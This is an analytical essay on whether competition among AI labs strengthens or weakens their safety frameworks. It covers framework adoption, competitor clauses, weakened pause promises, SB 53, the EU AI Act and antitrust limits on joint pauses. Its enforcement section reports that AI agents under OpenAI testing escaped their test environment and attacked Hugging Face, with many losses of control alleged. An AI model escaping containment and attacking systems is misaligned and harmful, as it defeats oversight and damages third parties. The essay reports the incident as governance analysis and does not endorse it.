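Anthropic has said since 2023 that competition could raise safety standards. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes the company's original reasoning. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, so it could keep growing only by solving the safety problems. If every leading lab adopted the same rule, labs competing to build the most capable model would first have to build good enough safeguards.

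By 2026 Anthropic was describing a broader hope that its policy would encourage rivals to introduce similar ones, which might then become industry standards or law. This depends on Anthropic doing well as a business. Rivals have little reason to imitate a company whose rules have held it back, but if Anthropic keeps its rules and still wins customers, they can't easily say that similar rules would lose them too much business.

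*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly argues that when one company commits to a measure, that is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical. Public comparisons may also affect how easily a company hires people and deals with regulators. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he found policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, so they more readily require what companies already do.

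In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had often led the way on safety and other companies had followed, though "sometimes they do something great and we follow them". Anthropic has since written part of this into its 2026 policy, in roughly the opposite of a competitor clause. GovAI notes that the policy commits the company to a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that they work better and the costs are comparable.

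### How quickly the upward moves spread

Only OpenAI published a safety framework within a few months of Anthropic's first, although Amodei said the other companies "all followed suit" in that time. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the early dates: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, in July 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic.

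Governments had stepped in by then. On 21 May 2024, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* set out promises by leading developers. METR counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that the signatories agreed to publish their danger thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. Meta and xAI published their frameworks the month of the summit, so the deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

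Anthropic and OpenAI may also have taken the idea from the same source. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it, so OpenAI could have heard about it without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's text still seems to have influenced other companies, since GovAI says many modelled their frameworks on it.

Safeguards against biological misuse spread faster. In May 2025 Anthropic activated filters that block requests and answers likely to help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI introduced comparable protections with ChatGPT Agent in July, and xAI reported similar filters in its August safety report on Grok 4. But the companies' models were becoming more capable in biology at about the same time, and OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for models that capable, so OpenAI would probably have added them that summer whatever Anthropic did.

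The spread of system cards is harder to date. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, but developers had been publishing shorter "model cards" for years. All five of the companies compared here have since published safety reports for at least some models, although OpenAI, Google and xAI each released models in 2025 before the reports were ready. Zhu cites research that found developers became less transparent after an early improvement.

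### Many companies adopted frameworks, but few adopted the demanding parts

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so ten months after the deadline, at least eight had not published one.

The frameworks that did appear were mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a low-scoring company may have better practices than its score suggests.

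The gap was widest in governance, where copying the best practices would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. OpenAI had the only strong advisory committee on safety decisions, and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual outside audits. Banks and nuclear operators have used arrangements like these for a long time, so AI companies can't say that nobody knows how to set them up. (G42 may find it easier to make ambitious promises because its models are further from the thresholds.)

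Promises to halt development or deployment also spread less widely than the frameworks. Freshfields reports that every Seoul signatory agreed not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Yet METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had no condition for halting development.

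Cost probably explains some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights. Companies can add watermarks fairly cheaply and advertise them, while protecting weights from skilled thieves is expensive and customers don't see the result.

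### The speeds compared

The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The "third adopter" is the third company to make a move, counting the one that went first. The costs are rough judgements.

| Move | First mover | Followers | Months to third adopter | Share of rivals that followed | Cost of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up:** publish a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google, May 2024; Meta and xAI, February 2025 | 8 | 4 of 4 | Low to publish, high to carry out |
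| **Up:** publish system cards | OpenAI, March 2023 | All four, for some models | Unclear | 4 of 4 | Low |
| **Up:** add stronger biological safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025; xAI, August 2025 | 3 | At least 2 of 4 | Moderate |
| **Up:** publish marked-up framework revisions | Anthropic | None by September 2026 | None | 0 of 4 | Very low |
| **Down:** relax military limits | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024; Meta, November 2024; Google, February 2025 | 10 | 3 of 3 that had limits | Low, apart from criticism |
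| **Down:** add a competitor clause | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025; Google, September 2025 | 11 | 2 of 4 | Very low |
| **Down:** release a model before its safety report | OpenAI, February 2025 | Google, March 2025; xAI, July 2025 | 5 | 2 of 4 | Low, apart from criticism |
| **Down:** weaken a promise to pause | Unclear | Four companies in all by June 2026 | Unclear | 3 of 4 | Loss of trust |
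| **Down:** offer sexual content | xAI, 2025 | None; OpenAI planned it and stopped | None | 0 of 4 | Low at first, high after the Grok scandal |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that version 3.0 of Google's framework, unlike version 2.0, formally allows Google to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses that allow this comparison as a recent departure from the usual practice of comparing a model with a baseline such as no AI at all.

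Only five of the nine rule changes have a usable figure for the time until a third company adopted them. The two that tightened rules took three and eight months, and the three that loosened rules took five, ten and eleven. The three-month figure is for the biological safeguards, which probably had a common cause. Without it, the only figure for tightening is eight months, which is within the range for loosening. The same five companies also appear throughout the table, so the rows aren't independent.

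The cases in the table are also famous, and a rule change often becomes famous because other companies make it too. If one company changes a rule and nobody follows, journalists may never write about it, so the table probably exaggerates how readily both tightening and loosening spread. It probably omits more loosening than tightening, because companies announce their improvements and often don't mention what they have weakened.

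Zhu's study avoids part of this problem because it traced every commitment through twelve framework revisions instead of picking well-known ones. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, companies weakened or removed 75%. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, and Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in some way. The result shows that companies loosened existing commitments more often than they tightened them, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall. It also can't show whether rivals influenced the changes.

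Rules may weaken without any influence from rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea, developed in studying the Challenger disaster, that people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from a rule when nothing goes wrong. The paper proposes comparing the dates of framework revisions with those of competitive events and safety incidents. If companies are getting used to breaking their own rules, the wording should become more permissive over time. If they are learning from experience, their capability thresholds should become more precise or stricter. Zhu's 75% fits better with companies getting used to breaking their rules, but nobody has yet compared the dates of the revisions with those of the events and incidents.

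### Why loosening might have an advantage

A company can delete a promise within a day but may need years to carry one out. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and activated the biological safeguards 20 months later. According to Karnofsky, this involved building filters into its products, updating them, dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and getting partners to run the same filters. A rival that wanted to match Anthropic would have to do much of this work too, whereas OpenAI added its competitor clause by writing a few paragraphs.

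Staff and customers may object when a company loosens its rules, but the company can avoid some of the objections by not announcing the change. xAI published no account of any of its four framework revisions. Zhu considers two explanations for silent changes. If the people who write a changelog don't know about every edit, they should miss strengthenings and weakenings about equally. If a company wants its public image to look better than its practice, it should leave out more of the weakenings, which is what Zhu found.

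A company can loosen a rule more easily if it doesn't announce the change, but competitors should then be slower to follow. When a company announces a new safeguard, competitors can copy it immediately.

Some rules also do little until nearly every company has them. Suppose five chatbots are equally popular and 100 people want help making a poison. Eighty will try every chatbot, and the other 20 will each use only one, with four people per chatbot. The first company to add a perfect filter stops only four people. Filters at four companies stop 16 in total, and the fifth company's filter stops the remaining 84.

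This works in reverse when companies remove their filters. The first company lets 84 people through, and the second lets through only four more, so the second company can truthfully say that its own filter was hardly protecting anyone. Anthropic's case against pausing on its own rests on similar reasoning. The argument is weaker for practices that help even if only one company adopts them. For example, readers can learn about a model from its system card whether or not other developers publish theirs.

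When a company breaks a promise, people may also doubt its next one. GovAI says Anthropic's ability to rebuild the trust it lost by dropping its pause promise will depend on whether it follows through on its new policy. Until then, Anthropic would get less credit for promising to pause again than it got in 2023. Its rivals would also gain less from promising to pause if outsiders no longer believe such promises.

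GovAI also worries that other companies will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new public risk reports, which take more work.

### Why loosening might not have an advantage

Visible safety practices that take little effort can spread as easily as loosened rules. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025 five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time. Max Tegmark told Axios there had been little or no interest at first. But xAI, which had taken part before, did not answer the 2026 survey.

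However, even practices that are easy to adopt don't always spread. Publishing a marked-up copy of a revised framework takes almost no effort, and Anthropic has done it for its last five revisions, but Zhu found no other company that does. By July 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Both practices could embarrass the company that adopts them, which may be why they have spread less than frameworks and system cards.

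Companies have been quickest to match one another's tighter commitments when those commitments did not yet require them to do anything. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development within days of each other, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on other well-resourced developers stopping too, and no company offered to stop first.

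Competitors didn't always copy a loosened rule, either. After xAI allowed sexual content, OpenAI abandoned its plan to do the same. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own later that year. The persuasion example is limited because Anthropic and Meta weren't tracking persuasion and had nothing to drop. Google also loosened its framework in the same revision by adding its competitor clause.

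The law can keep a tightened rule in place once it has spread. California, New York and the EU now expect large developers to publish frameworks, so a company there can't simply withdraw its own. But Karnofsky sees no sign that lawmakers are close to requiring a pause or other ambitious measures. If lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, a promise that companies abandon early may never become law.

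### What labour and environmental standards suggest

Governments also compete for business, and researchers have spent decades studying whether this leads them to weaken their rules. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can strengthen environmental rules instead, which he called the "California effect". US law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers met those limits because they wanted to sell cars there, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level. A company that has paid to meet a strict rule has good reason to want its competitors to face it too.

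California could keep cars that broke its rules out of a huge market, but Anthropic's rivals can ignore its framework and still sell to everyone. The EU is more like California. Its influence should be strongest on how companies train and test models, because developing a separate model for each region would be expensive. It should have less influence on rules about use, which a company can vary by country. After the Grok scandal, for example, xAI blocked some images of real people only where they were illegal.

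Gareth Porter also questioned the race to the bottom in a 1999 article on trade and pollution. He argued that competition may stop rapidly industrialising countries from raising weak standards or enforcing them, but doesn't necessarily make countries lower their standards. He called this being "stuck at the bottom".

Porter's idea fits the low framework scores better than a race does. Most companies never adopted dedicated risk executives or outside audits, even though another company had shown it could be done. Competition may not be the main reason, since appointing a risk executive would hardly slow a company down. Porter's idea fits pause promises less well, because several companies made them and then weakened them.

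In a 2007 study of how American states enforced federal pollution laws, David Konisky tested whether states responded to competing states mainly when those competitors were more lenient, as they should in a race to the bottom. He found that states did respond to their competitors, but he did not find this one-sided pattern.

Studies of labour rights suggest that written rules and actual practice can spread differently. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found that developing countries tended to have stronger labour laws if they exported to countries with strong laws, but the link with how they treated workers in practice was weaker. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that countries' labour standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere, more clearly in enforcement than in law. If AI companies behave similarly, their published frameworks could converge on the same good practices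 without any improvement in their testing or security.

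## What has stopped or reversed a loosening?

AI companies have restored limits, or abandoned plans to loosen them, in only a few known cases. xAI restored some limits on sexualised images, and OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract and shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. None of these reversals involved a safety framework, although several governments have passed laws about such frameworks.

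### What the laws require when a company weakens its framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

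Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pause promise and published the new policy and its reasons, which is as much as the law would have required. Companies also have some room to decide that an edit is too minor to report, because the law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

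SB 53 is stricter about safety reports. By the day a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. OpenAI, Google and xAI all missed that standard at least once in 2025, before the law applied. The law exempts access given mainly for evaluating a model, so a company might still call a release a test, but that would be hard to argue for a product anyone can use. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that they had three days of access or none.

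New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and justify material changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the act. Those rules could eventually make New York's law more demanding than California's.

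The European Union comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the Act as an example of law raising safety practices in a coordinated way. A company that rewrites its own safety framework still has these duties. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but they largely define "acceptable" themselves, so that standard can change. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

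### Enforcement so far

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes on average.

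The first serious test of SB 53 showed how narrow it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that cause actual harm.

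California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to every kind of business (p. 1). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation too, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

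If Bonta wins, companies will have a better reason to keep their public assurances, whether or not an AI law covers them. But the case concerns promises that OpenAI allegedly broke while they were still in place, so a win would do little to stop a company that rewrites its promise before breaking it.

A year earlier, the California Attorney General's Office had tried negotiating instead. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, restructured in October 2025, the office negotiated concessions, including that safety "will be prioritized", according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office now alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. Few of OpenAI's competitors hold charitable assets for the state to protect, so it could not easily negotiate the same terms with them.

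The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, far more than California can. No such fine over a weakened framework has been made public yet.

### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a more ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law. Suppose one company promises outside tests before every release and another promises to "consider" them. If both skip the tests, only the first has violated its framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second's wording.

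Anthropic's 2026 rewrite looks a little like this, since the company replaced its pause commitment with non-binding goals. However, it gave other reasons for the change, and a $1 million penalty would hardly matter to a company of its size. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more. It is too early to tell whether the law has made frameworks vaguer. A good test would compare the companies it covers with similar ones below its revenue threshold.

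A legal minimum would largely solve this problem, because a company could not reduce its duties by promising less. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. California is considering something similar. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

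The case against a fixed minimum is that it may soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. These are reasonable defences of disclosure as a first step, but in the meantime disclosure gives a company no reason to keep a costly promise unless it fears what the public or legislators will do with the information.

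Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If it does, companies may be able to follow federal standards instead of some state requirements, but only where the two are substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A much weaker federal standard would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state laws directly.

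### Why rivals can't simply agree on a floor

Elm and Oak, the imaginary companies that both did worse by dropping their bans on military use, could avoid this by signing a contract to keep their bans. But such a contract might violate competition law. If the only two suppliers agree not to sell to a buyer, the buyer can no longer make them compete for its business, whatever the suppliers' motives.

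A joint pause raises a similar problem. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the main legal risks of cooperation between AI companies, along with price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. An agreement to delay new models is easy to describe as one. Sharing test methods or accident reports carries much less legal risk, as long as the companies don't also reveal their prices or release plans.

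Good intentions may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group of competitors could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed on minimum safety standards to keep competition from lowering them would be making a fairly similar argument.

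Some AI companies already cooperate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that year. None of this commits a company to keep a restriction if its rivals drop theirs. Felstead adds that fear of an antitrust case can discourage useful cooperation even if the companies would win.

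Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Both could be right, because companies can compare safety tests under existing law, but a binding promise to pause together would be much riskier without some legal protection.

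On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will probably need evidence of an actual agreement, because US courts don't normally accept similar behaviour alone as proof. Anyone trying to prove that companies copied one another's loosened rules faces much the same difficulty. Even a weak case may make executives more careful about publicly endorsing a slowdown.

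In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies that want to share safety research, but it probably wouldn't be enough for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

Regulation is a simpler way for companies to get a common minimum standard. US law generally allows competitors to lobby together for regulation, and they don't need an agreement with one another to obey a law that binds them all. Anthropic's call for binding rules is therefore more practical than a pact among the leading developers, provided that legislators are willing to act.

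### What employees and customers achieved

Public pressure led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon contract within days. OpenAI had published part of the text, so critics could point to the weak surveillance clause and ask for a stronger one. The rise in downloads of Claude also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to respond. OpenAI gave up little by amending the contract, because it kept the deal.

Employees had less success getting their companies to turn down business. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but mainly because of the government's statements and thin evidence, so the brief probably deserves little credit. Despite the open letter from employees of both companies, OpenAI kept its contract and Google signed a classified deal. Google's staff had more success against Project Maven in 2018, but that was a single project,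 and the Pentagon wasn't punishing a competitor for refusing at the time.

Just Security argued in February 2026 that the scarcity of leading models gave their makers bargaining power, but only if they used it together. Employees can organise across companies more freely than executives can agree on whom to supply. If researchers at several companies had refused to work on the same contract, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace one supplier with another. But employees signed letters and briefs, and few resigned.

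SB 53 bars companies from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, these employees can also report broken safety promises. The law does not protect them if they report lawful changes to a framework or go to journalists. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, which may leave out some of the people who test models before release.

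### Which pressures have the best evidence behind them

Government action with immediate consequences has the best record of stopping or reversing a loosening. xAI announced its main limits on Grok days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and it tied one of those limits to local law. Pressure from staff and the public has the second-best record. It contributed to two reversals at OpenAI, though commercial reasons may also have contributed, and it did not stop Google's deal.

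Courts rank third, because Lin's order shielded a company that kept its restrictions from most of the punishment for doing so, but didn't lead any rival to restore a limit. Disclosure laws rank fourth. They are new, and no company is known to have restored a weakened promise because of one. Agreements among rivals rank last, because the leading companies have never made a binding agreement to keep a restriction.

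The table shows how far the law reaches each kind of loosening.

| Loosening | What the law requires | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing sexualised images of real people | The EU requires reasonable safeguards against images made without consent | Offer other sexual content |
| Releasing a model before its safety report | California requires the report by release day | Publish a brief one |
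| Shortening testing windows | California requires disclosure of outsiders' role; the EU's code gives 20 business days as a guide | In California, give testers as little time as it likes |
| Weakening a pause promise or adding a competitor clause | California requires publication and a justification | Go ahead with the change |
| No longer tracking persuasion | The EU's code covers harmful manipulation; SB 53's definition of catastrophe does not | Drop the subject from its Californian framework |
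| Allowing lawful military use | Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act covers it | Accept whatever terms the buyer wants |
| Making a private exception for one customer | No general duty to announce it | Leave the public policy unchanged |

Lawful military use is the largest gap in regulation. SB 53 excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU excludes military systems. The US government could impose limits, but it is also the customer asking suppliers to remove them. Chatham House contrasts this with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which binding treaties govern, however imperfectly. Limits on military AI depend mostly on contract negotiations, and Just Security notes that a supplier has no practical way to check how its model is used in classified work.

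Private exceptions are nearly as hard to stop or reverse. Employees who know about one may not be free to speak, and customers can't react to it unless somebody leaks the terms or a court releases them.
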